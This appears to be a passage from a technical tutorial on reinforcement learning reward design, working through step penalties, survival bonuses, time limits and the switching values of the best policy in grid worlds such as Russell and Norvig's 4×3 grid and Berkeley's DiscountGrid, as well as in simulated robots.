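The Last Moment problem, a small example from Pardo and colleagues, has the same structure. The agent can stay for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every remaining step. If the agent can observe how much time remains, it can learn to jump on the last step; otherwise, its best option is to stay.

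A deadline can make an agent hurry even when there is no step penalty. In another of their examples, a car stuck in a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead, and the only reward is 1 for getting there. Staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but carries a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. An agent that saw the remaining time learned to vary how often it overtook according to the time and distance left. Agents that didn't see the remaining time settled on various fixed mixtures of staying and overtaking.

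A third example shows how much the treatment of the end matters when the rewards stay the same. A small grid has one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and episodes stop after 3 steps. The researchers trained three agents:

| How the program treated the limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| As an end, with the remaining time visible | Go to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stand still |
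| As an end, with no clock | Always head for the nearest goal, even if there isn't enough time |
| As a cut-off, with bootstrapping | Always head for the goal worth 50 |

The first agent solved the three-step task correctly, and the third solved the task without a time limit correctly. The second did neither.

The researchers also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that receives rewards for moving forward and a bonus for every step it stays up. With a visible limit of 300 steps, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, when falling no longer meant losing future rewards. Without a clock and with γ = 1, it sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, it learned to hop for at least a million steps from training episodes of only 200 steps.

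### When the reward arrives

Two programs can use the same reward values and still define different tasks if they give the rewards at different times. In the corridor, the last move gives both r and the exit reward. Other programs give a reward for entering a square or for leaving it. A third common method adds a separate "exit" action, which the agent takes after reaching an exit square. Lecture notes from the Czech Technical University describe a terminal reward as the reward for this action, the only one available in a terminal state.

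DeNero and Klein use this method in their grid-world program. The agent receives the living reward when it leaves an ordinary square. In an exit square its only action is "exit", which gives the reward assigned to that square and no living reward. This action takes an extra step, so the exit reward is discounted one more time. A course project page at George Mason University warns students that their return may therefore be lower than they expect.

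These small differences can change the best policy. The table gives values for the corridor with γ = 0.9, r = 1.05 and a goal worth +10.

| When rewards arrive | Walk to the goal | Stand still |
|---|---|---|
| r on every move, exit reward on the last move | **10.82** | 10.50 |
| On entering a square (no r on entering the goal) | 10.20 | **10.50** |
| On leaving a square, with a separate exit action | 10.23 | **10.50** |

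The last two methods always give the same best policy. The agent starts in the same square under every policy, so the return when it is rewarded for leaving squares equals the starting square's reward plus γ times the return when it is rewarded for entering them. Two comments in DeNero and Klein's code contradict each other about which of these methods Russell and Norvig's textbook uses, but this doesn't affect which policy is best.

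To make the other methods match the corridor, a designer has to adjust the exit rewards. If rewards arrive on entering a square, the designer adds r to each exit reward, so the goal becomes 11.05 and the pit −8.95. If there is a separate exit action, the designer divides each exit reward by γ, which gives 11.11 and −11.11.

When exiting is a separate action, raising the living reward by c also differs from adding c to every reward, because the exit step has its own reward, which doesn't include the living reward. This matters even for an agent that restarts immediately and without penalty. Walking to the goal now takes seven steps, and only six of them include the living reward r, so the agent averages (10 + 6r)/7 per step. Standing still averages r, which is better if r is above 10. If the exit action also earns r, walking to the goal averages 10/7 + r, which is better than standing still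 for every r.

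## Calculating where the best policy switches

An offset c changes a policy's value from V to V + cL, where L is the policy's discounted lifetime. Two policies are therefore equally good when V₁ + cL₁ = V₂ + cL₂. Solving for c gives the offset at which they tie:

**c = (V₁ − V₂)/(L₂ − L₁)**

The policy with the longer lifetime is better above this offset, and the other policy is better below it. If the lifetimes are equal, no offset changes the policies' ranking.

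In the corridor, the original step reward is 0, so the offset equals the new step reward r. With γ = 1, stepping into the pit has V = −10 and L = 1, while walking to the goal has V = 10 and L = 6. Their returns are equal when r = (−10 − 10)/(6 − 1) = −4.

### Straight lines and their upper edge

Plotted against the offset c, each policy's value is a straight line with height V at c = 0 and slope L. The best value available at a given offset is the height of the highest line there. The highest pieces of these lines form an upper edge, and the switching values are the offsets where that edge bends because one line overtakes another.

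Many crossings lie below the upper edge of the lines, so the best policy doesn't change there. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the lines for the pit and for standing still cross at r = −1.11, where both policies are worth −11.1 but walking to the goal is worth 0.70.

The edge gets steeper from left to right, which means that **the lifetime of the best policy never falls as the offset rises**. To prove this, suppose policy A is best at offset c and policy B is best at a larger offset c′. Then:

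V_A + cL_A ≥ V_B + cL_B

V_B + c′L_B ≥ V_A + c′L_A

Adding the two inequalities and canceling the V terms leaves (c′ − c)(L_B − L_A) ≥ 0. Since c′ is larger than c, L_B can't be smaller than L_A.

The proof assumes only that lifetimes are finite. It doesn't show that a higher offset makes success more likely, because an agent that lives longer may be taking a safer route to the goal or avoiding the goal.

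If the same policy is best at both ends of a range of offsets, it is also best everywhere in between, because the lines are straight and no other line is above that policy's line at either end. A designer who is unsure whether the step reward should be −0.5 or −0.1 can solve the task at those two values. If the same policy is best at both, the choice between them doesn't affect which policy is best.

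The first inequality can also be rearranged as V_A − V_B ≥ c(L_B − L_A), and the right side is at least 0 if c is. So as a positive offset grows, the best policy's value under the *original* rewards stays the same or falls. The same holds as a negative offset becomes more negative. If an offset has lowered this value, a larger offset of the same sign won't raise it again.

To find all the switching values of a task, we can start with the best policies at two distant offsets and calculate where their lines cross. We then solve the task at the crossing. If a third policy does better there, we repeat the procedure with that policy and each of the first two. Otherwise, the crossing is a switching value. To get each policy's line, we evaluate the policy twice, once with the original rewards to get V and once with a reward of 1 on every step before the end to get L. In the corridor with γ = 0.9,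 going to the pit is best at r = −10 and standing still is best at r = 5. Their lines cross at −1.11, where going to the goal is best, and the goal policy's line crosses the other two at −4.32 and 1.11. No other policy does better at either point, so these are the switching values.

### The corridor's switching values

The corridor has two switching values at any discount factor above 0:

| γ | Pit is best below | Goal is best between | Stalling is best above |
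|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −4.02 | −4.02 and 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | −4.32 | −4.32 and 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | −10.65 | −10.65 and 10 | 10 |

The upper value has a simple formula. Suppose the goal is n moves away and has an exit reward of G on the last move. We can write the value of walking there as the value of standing still plus a correction:

r/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · [G/γ − r/(1 − γ)]

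If the bracket is positive, walking to the goal is better than standing still, and a shorter walk is better than a longer one. If the bracket is negative, standing still is better. It equals zero at

**r = G(1 − γ)/γ**

The distance n has dropped out, because it affects only the size of the correction and not its sign. An agent next to the goal and an agent a thousand squares away should therefore start stalling at the same step reward. For G = 10, the bound is 1.11 at γ = 0.9, 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. A small positive step reward that is harmless at one discount factor can therefore cause stalling after someone raises γ to make the agent plan further ahead. (If the exit reward comes one step later, as in grid-world programs with a separate exit action, the bound is G(1 − γ).)

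The bound also applies when moves are unreliable, as long as the agent has a risk-free way both to reach the goal and to stay away from every exit. If there are several exits, G is the largest exit reward.

The lower switching value does depend on distance. With γ = 1, going to the goal gives a higher return than going to the pit if the step reward r is above −20 divided by the number of extra moves the goal requires. From the start, the goal takes five extra moves, so the switching value is −4. If it took twenty, the two returns would be equal at r = −1.

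The switching value depends on the agent's square. One square to the right of the start, the pit is two moves away and the goal is five, so the agent should head for the pit only when r is below −6.67. On the next square, the switching value is −20. On the three squares after that, the goal is nearer than the pit, so no negative step reward makes the pit the better exit. As r falls, the best action therefore switches toward the pit one square at a time, whereas at the stalling bound it changes on all squares at once.

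With γ = 1, the stalling bound is 0 only because every step in the corridor has the same reward. If rewards differ between squares, endless stalling becomes best once the offset makes the average reward positive on any loop the agent can repeat forever. For example, if most squares give a reward of −3 per visit but two neighboring squares give −1, an offset just above 1 is enough to make moving back and forth between those two squares the best policy.

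### The 4×3 grid world

Moves never fail in the corridor, so its switching values involve only distance and exit rewards. Russell and Norvig's grid in *Making Complex Decisions* adds risk. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each, and an agent that hits a wall or the edge of the grid stays where it is. There is no discounting, and the standard step reward is −0.04. The best policy at that value is:

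| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | → | → | → | **+1** |
| **2** | ↑ | wall | ↑ | **−1** |
| **1** | ↑ (start) | ← | ← | ← |

Squares are labeled (column, row), so the start is (1,1) and the −1 exit is (4,2). From the start, two routes lead to the +1 exit in five moves. One goes up the left side and along the top, away from the −1 exit. The other goes along the bottom and up the third column, where a slip to the right from (3,2) ends the episode with −1.

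Russell and Norvig describe the policy at −0.04 and in four other ranges of the step reward. An exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* then asks for all the switching values, with the hint that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the step reward. Solving the grid's equations gives ten ranges. Each row of the table gives the one change from the row above, except for the last:

| Step reward | Change in the policy | Average moves from the start | Chance of ending at +1 |
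|---|---|---|---|
| below −1.6497 | nearest exit from every square | 5.02 | 11% |
| −1.6497 to −1.5643 | (3,2) turns from right to up | 5.13 | 21% |
| −1.5643 to −0.7311 | (3,1) turns from right to up | 5.91 | 81% |
| −0.7311 to −0.4526 | (1,1) turns from right to up | 6.33 | 96% |
| −0.4526 to −0.0850 | (4,1) turns from up to left | 6.36 | 97% |
| −0.0850 to −0.0448 | (2,1) turns from right to left | 6.68 | 99% |
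| −0.0448 to −0.0274 | (3,1) turns from up to left | 6.68 | 99% |
| −0.0274 to −0.0221 | (3,2) turns from up to left | 7.68 | 100% |
| −0.0221 to 0 | (4,1) turns from left to down | 7.68 | 100% |
| above 0 | the agent avoids both exits | no end | 0% |

The third column never falls, as the proof requires. The chance of reaching the +1 exit rises with that column until the step reward becomes positive, then drops to zero.

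In an assignment from the University of Waterloo, students work out how the best policy changes as the step reward rises from −1.6 to −0.5. Without discounting, the best action changes in squares (3,1) and (1,1). An agent that begins in the start square then reaches the good exit 96% of the time instead of 21%, but takes 1.2 more moves on average.

### Why the arrows turn

**The corner below the −1 exit, (4,1).** If the agent moves up, it enters the exit with probability 0.8, slips left to (3,1) with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put. Moving left swaps the first two probabilities. So the agent should move up exactly when (3,1) is worth less than −1. With the policy in the fourth row of the table, (3,1) is worth 0.578 + 3.487r, which equals −1 at r = −0.4526. Below that value, the agent does better to take the −1 exit than to make the long walk to the other one.

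When the reward per move is above −0.0221, the agent should move down from this corner, into the edge of the grid. It then can't slip into the −1 exit, but it leaves the corner only by slipping left, which takes ten moves on average. Moving left takes about 1.1 moves but has a one-in-nine chance of ending at −1, which lowers the return by about 1.77 near the switching value. Avoiding that risk raises the expected return by 1.77/9, or about 0.197, but takes 8.9 extra moves, so moving down is better only if each move lowers the return by less than about 0.022.

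At (3,2), the square to the left of the −1 exit, the agent should move right into the exit if the step reward is below −1.6497. Between −1.6497 and −0.0274, it should move up, toward the +1 exit, even though each attempt has a 10% chance of slipping into the −1 exit. Above −0.0274, it should push left against the wall until it slips up or down, which takes five moves on average.

From (2,1), the square next to the start, turning right leads past the −1 exit and turning left leads around the wall. Going right takes 5.071 moves on average and has an expected exit reward of 0.7294. Going left takes 7.932 moves on average and has an expected exit reward of 0.9726. The formula gives (0.7294 − 0.9726)/(7.932 − 5.071) = −0.0850, so going left is better if the penalty per move is less than 0.085.

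On (3,1), the third square of the bottom row, the best move changes twice as the step reward rises, from right to up at −1.5643 and from up to left at −0.0448. The second switch is close to the standard step reward of −0.04, so up and left are almost equally good at that reward. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, calculates the expected value of the next square at −0.04 as 0.6511 for the long way around and 0.6323 for the short way past the −1 exit. A deadline can also change the best move. Russell and Norvig point out that an agent on (3,1) with only three steps left has to go up to have any chance of reaching the +1 exit, while one with a hundred steps left can take the safe route.

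From the start, (1,1), both routes take five moves if nothing goes wrong, but the bottom route is 0.42 moves shorter on average because some attempts end early at the −1 exit. It also lowers the chance of reaching the good exit from 96% to 81%. The agent should take the bottom route when the reward per move is below −0.7311. A designer who looked only at average episode length could mistake the switch to the bottom route for an improvement.

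### Checking the published ranges

All but two of the step rewards in the table agree with those in the third edition of the textbook. Russell and Norvig give the first switching value as −1.6284 instead of −1.6497, and the lower limit of the range ending at −0.0850 as −0.4278 instead of −0.4526. The second difference is easy to check with the rule for the corner. At r = −0.4278, (3,1) is worth −0.91 even if the agent would still move up from the corner, so moving left is already better.

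These differences have little practical effect. The printed range from −0.4278 to −0.0850 lies inside the calculated one, so the book's policy is right throughout that range. Its policy for values below −1.6284 is wrong only between −1.6497 and −1.6284, and only at (3,2). The book draws four optimal policies for different ranges and mentions six others, making ten in total, as in the table.

Gao's lecture notes show the same grid flipped vertically, with the start at the top left. For step rewards below −1.6284, the policy in the notes moves the agent from the square beside the −1 exit toward the +1 exit, which Gao says is better on average. In the textbook, the agent instead heads for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1. The textbook is right for very low step rewards. At r = −2, moving into the −1 exit from this square is worth −3.57, while heading for the +1 exit is worth −3.90. Gao's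 arrows for this case all match the second row of the table, so they are optimal between −1.6497 and −1.5643.

Programs and editions also differ in when the agent receives its rewards. Hahsler's *MDP* implements a version of the example in which each move gives a reward of −0.04, except a move into an exit, which gives only the exit's +1 or −1. Every square is then worth 0.04 more than in the third edition, so the start rises from 0.705 to 0.745. Since all squares gain the same amount, the best policy doesn't change, and without discounting the switching values don't change either.

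The standard step reward of −0.04 is close to two switching values. An offset of −0.005 changes the best action in (3,1), and an offset of +0.013 changes it in (3,2). Only the second change affects an agent that begins at the start and follows the best policy, because it sometimes slips from the top row into (3,2) but never reaches (3,1). An offset above 0.04 makes the step reward positive, and the agent should then never end the episode.

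### Policies that never reach an exit

Every policy in the table except the last is proper, since even an agent that pushes against walls eventually slips sideways and reaches an exit. The policy for positive step rewards is improper. The agent has to move left on (3,3) and (3,2) and down on (4,1), because every other action on those squares could take it into an exit. On the remaining squares it can take any action.

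Without discounting, all such policies have an infinite return, which breaks *value iteration*, a standard method for finding the best policy. The program begins with an estimate of 0 for every square. In each sweep, it replaces every estimate with the square's reward plus the average estimate of the next square under the best action. After k sweeps, an estimate equals the largest total the agent can expect from its first k rewards. If r = 0.01 and γ = 1, an agent can collect 0.01 per step indefinitely, so the estimate for the start grows without limit, reaching at least 10 after a thousand sweeps and at least 100 after ten thousand.

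Discounting fixes this because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.02, the estimate for the start converges to 2, the value of staying in the grid forever. The proof doesn't cover γ = 1, where the errors may not shrink. Russell and Norvig add that similar results hold without discounting if the task has terminal states and meets certain technical conditions.

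The stopping rule has a related problem. In *Making Complex Decisions*, the program stops when the largest change in a sweep is below ε(1 − γ)/γ, where ε is the error the user will tolerate. With γ = 1 this threshold is zero, and the change can't be below zero, so the program never stops, even if the estimates have settled. Hahsler's code stops when the change is less than *or equal to* the threshold. At a step reward of −0.04 it finishes after 58 sweeps, when the estimates stop changing. At a positive step reward it wouldn't finish, because the estimates would keep rising.

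*Policy iteration*, another standard method, can fail even when all rewards are negative. It starts with some policy, calculates that policy's value in every state, and then looks for better actions. One exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* has two ordinary states, with rewards of −1 and −2, and a terminal state. Action *a* usually moves the agent from one ordinary state to the other, while action *b* has a 10% chance of ending the episode. If the initial policy chooses *a* in both states, the episode never ends. The value equations then have no solution, because under one the first state is worth 1.25 less than the second, and under the other it is worth 2.5 more. Policy iteration therefore can't evaluate the initial policy. With γ below 1, the equations have a solution and the method can proceed.

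### The Berkeley grid-world assignment

In one of the assignments from UC Berkeley's *The Pac-Man Projects*, students apply reinforcement learning to Russell and Norvig's grid, the game Pacman and a simulated crawling robot. One exercise turns the problem around: students choose a discount factor, a slipping probability and a living reward to produce a given behavior. Berkeley's CS 188 handout from spring 2025 sets it on a map that DeNero and Klein call DiscountGrid in their code, with five rows and five columns:

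| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | |
| | wall | | | |
| | wall | **+1** | wall | **+10** |
| start | | | | |
| **−10** | **−10** | **−10** | **−10** | **−10** |

The bottom row is a cliff. The five behaviors are:

1. Prefer the close exit (+1) and risk the cliff.
2. Prefer the close exit but avoid the cliff.
3. Prefer the distant exit (+10) and risk the cliff.
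4. Prefer the distant exit but avoid the cliff.
5. Avoid both exits and the cliff, so that the episode never ends.

The agent accounts for the probability of slipping when it chooses its policy, but in the assignment the policy is judged by the route the agent would take if it never slipped. The close exit is three moves from the start along the cliff and seven along the top of the map. The distant exit is five moves from the start along the cliff and nine along the top.

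With no slipping and no discounting, the living reward alone can produce three of the five behaviors. The agent takes a separate action to exit, which has no living reward, so the returns are −10 + r for stepping off the cliff, 1 + 3r for the close exit and 10 + 5r for the distant one. The switching values are −5.5, −4.5 and 0:

- **Below −5.5:** the agent should step off the cliff, which isn't on the list.
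- **Between −5.5 and −4.5:** it should take the short route to the close exit (behavior 1).
- **Between −4.5 and 0:** it should take the short route to the distant exit (behavior 3).
- **Above 0:** it should never leave (behavior 5).

The lifetimes in these ranges, counted in steps that have a living reward, are 1, 3, 5 and infinity. Behaviors 2 and 4 are impossible without slipping. A longer route to the same exit can be better than a shorter one only if further steps are worth more than finishing, and in that case never finishing is even better.

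Slipping gives the agent a reason to take the longer routes, because it could fall off while moving along the cliff. The program's default settings (γ = 0.9, a total slipping probability of 0.2 and a living reward of 0) produce behavior 4. From the start, going up toward the safe route is worth about 2.9, while moving right along the cliff is worth about 0.6. To get behavior 2, students can lower the discount factor. The distant exit is two moves farther than the close one on both routes, so without slipping or a living reward, the close exit is better if 10γ² < 1, or γ is below about 0.32. With γ = 0.3 and the default slipping probability, the agent takes the safe route to the close exit.

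Behavior 5 requires a living reward above the stalling bound. Since exiting is a separate action, the bound is G(1 − γ), which is 1 for an exit worth 10 and γ = 0.9. George Mason University's course page gives a sample command with γ = 0.9, a slipping probability of 0.2 and a living reward of 10. With these settings, an endless episode is worth 100 to an agent that has reached the safe upper part of the map, ten times as much as the best exit.

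## Choosing a step penalty or a survival bonus

The grid worlds above are small enough to solve exactly, so we can calculate the best policy for any step reward. A walking robot or a simulated car has far too many states for that, but a designer can still find a safe range for the step reward from a few numbers about how an episode can end and how soon.

### Listing the ways an episode can end

The designer first lists every condition that stops an episode, its exit reward, and the fewest steps in which the agent can reach it. Here is a list for a robot that delivers parcels in an office building:

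| Ending | Exit reward | Soonest |
|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the parcel | +10 | 60 steps |
| The robot falls down the stairs | −10 | 5 steps |
| The robot leaves the mapped area | 0 | 30 steps |
| The program reaches its time limit | 0 | 1,000 steps |

Designers tend to forget that leaving the mapped area ends the episode, because this rule exists for the simulator's convenience. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a robot task whose episodes end if the height of the robot's base leaves the range from 0.6 to 1.0 meters, or if the robot drifts past the side edge of the terrain. Walking off the side therefore needs an exit reward as much as a fall does. A time limit counts as an exit only if the program treats the cut-off as a real end instead of bootstrapping.

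The step reward r should be zero or negative if the agent is supposed to finish, and zero or positive if every ending is a failure. The delivery robot is supposed to finish, so its step reward should be a penalty. The other ways its episode can end limit how large that penalty can be.

It is safer to choose r as a rate per second and multiply it by the step length. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) does this for a robot that acts every 0.02 seconds. It divides the fall penalty by the step length before this multiplication, so a fall gives a reward of −4 however often the robot acts. The discount factor γ also applies per step, so if the step length is halved, a γ of 0.99 has to become about 0.995 to keep the same discount per second.

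### How large a step penalty can be

Suppose that γ = 1 and that an attempt to deliver the parcel takes n steps on average, with an average exit reward of A. A shortcut out of the episode takes m steps and has an exit reward of E. The formula for a tie between two policies then gives the largest safe penalty:

**size of the step penalty < (A − E)/(n − m)**

In the corridor this ratio is 20/5, so the switching value is −4. For the delivery robot, the answer depends heavily on how well it can already do its job. The table assumes that each failed attempt ends on the stairs.

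| Robot | Success rate | n | A | Limit set by the stairs | Limit set by leaving the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 100% | 60 | 10 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| Half-trained | 50% | 200 | 0 | 0.051 | no penalty is safe |
| Beginner | 5% | 400 | −9 | 0.0025 | no penalty is safe |

With a step reward of −0.1, the trained robot should deliver the parcel. For the half-trained robot, attempting the delivery is worth −20, falling down the stairs immediately −10.5, and leaving the map −3. A robot that learns to leave the map stops practicing deliveries, so it may never become skilled enough for delivering to be the better choice.

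The designer therefore has to choose a penalty small enough for an agent that is still learning, even though a much larger one would work for a skilled agent. Giving the forgotten exit the same −10 as the stairs helps. Starting some episodes close to the destination also helps, because the agent succeeds more often and takes fewer steps.

*Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) trains a two-legged robot whose episode ends if its head or torso touches the ground or if its head and torso collide. The reward includes a constant survival term, partly to keep the robot from learning to end episodes early at the start of training.

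### A failure penalty that is always large enough

The limits above require a guess about the agent's skill. When γ is below 1, a large enough penalty for failure removes the need for that guess. If the step reward is never lower than r, an agent that stays in the episode forever gets at least r/(1 − γ). An agent that fails on the current step gets r plus the exit reward. Failing is therefore never better than living on if

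**exit reward for failing ≤ rγ/(1 − γ)**

For r = −1, this limit is −9 at γ = 0.9, −99 at γ = 0.99 and −999 at γ = 0.999. If the step reward varies, for instance because the robot also loses reward for using energy, r has to be the lowest possible step reward. Without discounting, no finite penalty is enough, since an endless episode at −1 per step has a return of minus infinity.

Under this rule, if γ were 0.99, the penalty of 4 for the robot's falls would be large enough as long as the ordinary reward never fell below −0.04 per step, or −2 per second. The same reward function clips each step's total to between −50 and 50. A penalty of 4 fits within those limits, but clipping would reduce a penalty of 99 to 50.

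If the reward for failing is exactly rγ/(1 − γ), failing is worth the same as an endless run of step penalties. With a constant r of −1 and γ = 0.99, every episode that ends in failure has a return of −100, however long it lasts, and so does wandering forever. The agent can do better only by reaching the goal, so it should try even if it succeeds only 5% of the time.

A penalty far beyond the limit removes this incentive to try. Suppose each attempt lasts 50 steps and ends either at the goal, with no extra reward, or in a fall, with an exit reward of −1,000. The agent should then attempt the task only if its chance of success is at least 90%. Below that, it does better to stand still and lose 1 per step forever.

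Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) discuss this as an objection to large collision penalties in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. While a car still drives badly, its best policy may be not to set off, and training can get stuck there. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and gradually raising it to its true value as the car improves. The final stage of training then uses the intended reward, so the smaller early penalty doesn't change which policy is best.

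Even a penalty of 99 makes learning noisier. In the 50-step example, the returns for a success and a fall differ by 60.5 with a penalty of 99 and by 6.1 with a penalty of 10. If falls are the main source of variation, detecting the same small difference between two policies takes about a hundred times as many episodes with the larger penalty.

Ending an episode early with a large penalty can also speed up learning. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping in Lunar Gravity* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to jump, and ends the episode with a large penalty if the launch is bad. According to the paper, this makes training faster and more stable because the robot spends less time in useless states after a failed launch. Without the penalty, the robot could learn to launch badly just to end the episode.

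### A penalty per step or a reward at the goal

A designer can avoid early termination by setting r to 0 and rewarding only the goal. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) calls this the *goal-reward representation*, in which the agent gets 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else. In the *action-penalty representation*, the agent gets −1 for every action and nothing extra for the goal.

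If reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode and γ is below 1, a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 1 per action rank all policies identically. A route of n steps has a return of γⁿ⁻¹ under the goal reward and −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) under the action penalty, and both increase with γⁿ. Without discounting, only the action penalty favors shorter routes, because every route to the goal has a return of 1 under the goal reward.

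An agent can take far longer to find the goal for the first time under one version than under the other. Koenig analyzes Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, the agent sets the estimate for the action it just took to the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. It always takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random.

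If all estimates start at 0 and only the goal gives a reward, every estimate stays at 0 until the agent reaches the goal. Until then, the agent moves at random. Suppose there is a chain of twenty states, each with one action that moves the agent forward and one that sends it back to the start. The agent has to choose correctly twenty times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million actions on average. Koenig credits Whitehead with proving that this kind of search can take a number of actions that grows exponentially with the number of states.

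With a penalty of −1 per action, the estimate for an action drops to −1 the first time the agent tries it. Untried actions in that state still have an estimate of 0, so the agent tries one of them on its next visit. Koenig proves that the number of actions before the first success then grows at most with the cube of the number of states. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) presents the same result as a correction to earlier work, which had concluded that such methods needed extra mechanisms to avoid exponential search.

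An agent with the goal reward searches just as efficiently without a step penalty if its estimates start at 1 instead of 0. The estimate for the first action it tries then drops to γ, so untried actions again have higher estimates. Koenig proves the equivalence with a formula that converts one agent's estimates into the other's without changing their order, so both agents always choose the same action if they break ties the same way. The search is efficient because the initial estimates are at least as high as the true values.

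An offset can therefore change how an agent explores even when it doesn't change the best policy. With a reward of +1 per step and estimates that start at 0, the estimate for the first action the agent tries rises to 1 while the others stay at 0. A purely greedy agent that returns to that state repeats the action. Restoring the incentive to explore would require initial estimates of at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

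These proofs assume that actions have deterministic outcomes and that each new estimate completely replaces the old one. When outcomes depend on chance, bad luck can push an estimate below the true value, and a greedy agent may then avoid a good action for a long time. The proofs also assume that the agent stores a separate estimate for each action. In a neural network, learning about one action changes the estimates for others, so an untried action may not keep its high initial value.

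The choice also affects how much risk the agent should take. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study robots that can fall into traps, such as staircases, and for which reaching the goal matters more than speed. They show that an action penalty without discounting guarantees a plan that reaches the goal whenever such a plan exists. With discounting, neither the action penalty nor the goal reward gives this guarantee.

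Suppose one route takes 100 steps and always succeeds, while another takes 50 steps but has a 30% chance of ending in a trap. The table shows the values if a trapped robot continues to lose 1 per step forever under the action penalty:

| Representation | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.37 | **0.43** |
| Action penalty, γ = 0.99 | −63.4 | **−57.6** |
| Action penalty, γ = 1 | **−100** | −∞ |

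Koenig and Liu explain the preference for the risky route by showing that discounting amounts to modeling an agent that is optimistic about uncertain outcomes. They also describe how to delete certain states so that standard planning programs can avoid the problem.

The undiscounted guarantee no longer holds if the program ends the episode when the robot falls into the trap. The risky route then takes 50 steps whether it succeeds or not, so its value is −50, which is better than the safe route's. For γ = 0.99, an exit reward of −99 for the trap gives exactly the discounted values in the table, and the risky route is still better. The safe route becomes better only when the exit reward is below about −130. A failure penalty can therefore be large enough to prevent deliberate failure but too small to make the agent choose the safe route.

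For a goal task, a sensible starting point is a discounted goal reward with no step penalty and high initial estimates, since this gives the agent no reason to fail on purpose or to stall. A designer who can't control the initial estimates can add a small step penalty and set the failure penalty by the rule above.

### Survival bonuses for simulated robots

In walking and balancing tasks, ending early usually means failure, so designers tend to give a positive reward for each step. Many of the robots that Gymnasium simulates with the physics program MuJoCo receive a "healthy" reward on each step. The web page *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020) reproduces code from Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym. On every step, the code adds the healthy reward to a reward for forward speed and subtracts a penalty for the effort of moving. The "terminate when unhealthy" setting determines whether the episode ends when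 the robot leaves its healthy range.

For some robots, the healthy range is a range of heights. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* tells users to set it to suit their robot's height. Its example loads the model of a different four-legged robot into the Ant environment and sets the limits to 0.48 and 0.68. If the limits are too narrow, ordinary steps end the episode, and if they are too wide, a robot can collapse and keep collecting the bonus.

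The size of the bonus varies surprisingly little across tasks. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gives Ant's healthy bonus as 1.0 per step. In *Rewards*, part of the documentation for another robot simulator, mjlab, the example configuration has an "alive" reward with a weight of 1.0 and a penalty on joint torques with a weight of −0.0001. But the effect of a bonus of 1 depends on the discount factor and the other rewards.

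To rule out early termination completely, a survival bonus must be at least as large as the total penalty on any step. Each step's total reward is then never negative, so ending the episode is never better than continuing. *HuMBLE* gives this as one purpose of its constant survival term, which keeps the total positive despite the penalties that regularize the robot's movements.

The reward on the final step is easy to get wrong. In the three environments that *SafeExplorer* describes, it differs each time:

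| Robot | Reward on the step that ends the episode |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | includes a penalty of −1 |
| Go1 | 0 |
| Ant | the healthy bonus of 1.0, minus the costs of control and contact |

Ant receives its bonus for being healthy even on the step when it becomes unhealthy. This extra bonus hardly matters, because at γ = 0.99 the robot still loses future bonuses worth 99 by falling. HalfCheetah's explicit penalty of 1 would, on its own, be enough to discourage ending the episode early only if the ordinary reward never fell below about −0.01 per step.

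### When standing still is the best policy

A robot can collect a survival bonus without doing its task. Standing and walking earn the same bonus at each step, but the bonus favors standing because a walking robot is more likely to fall and lose all future bonuses.

Suppose a standing robot receives s per step, including the bonus, and never falls. Walking adds m per step but carries a probability p of falling on each step, and a fall costs an extra F. Walking is the better policy if

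**m > p × (F + sγ/(1 − γ))**

The bracketed term is the total loss from a fall. With F = 0, s = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 99, so a survival bonus of 1 per step deters the robot from risking a fall as much as an explicit penalty of 99 would.

Rewards for following a speed command often add to s as well. A common form is exp(−error²/0.25), where the error is the difference between the actual and commanded speeds in meters per second. A robot commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s gets 1 per step for walking at that speed and 0.37 for standing still, so m = 0.63. At γ = 0.99, walking is better if the chance of a fall is below 1.7% per step. If the designer adds a survival bonus of 1, the limit drops to 0.47%, which at 50 steps per second is about one fall every four seconds. A robot that falls more often than that, as it will early in training, should then stand still.

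*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports this behavior on hard terrain such as stepping stones and balance beams. A robot trained from scratch tends to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid falling, and with the exponential speed reward alone it never crosses. Other researchers have added a reward for getting closer to a target position, but this robot doesn't track its position. The paper instead adds a bonus whenever the forward speed is within a band around the commanded speed. In the formula above, the bonus raises m, the reward for moving, and leaves the reward lost by falling about the same.

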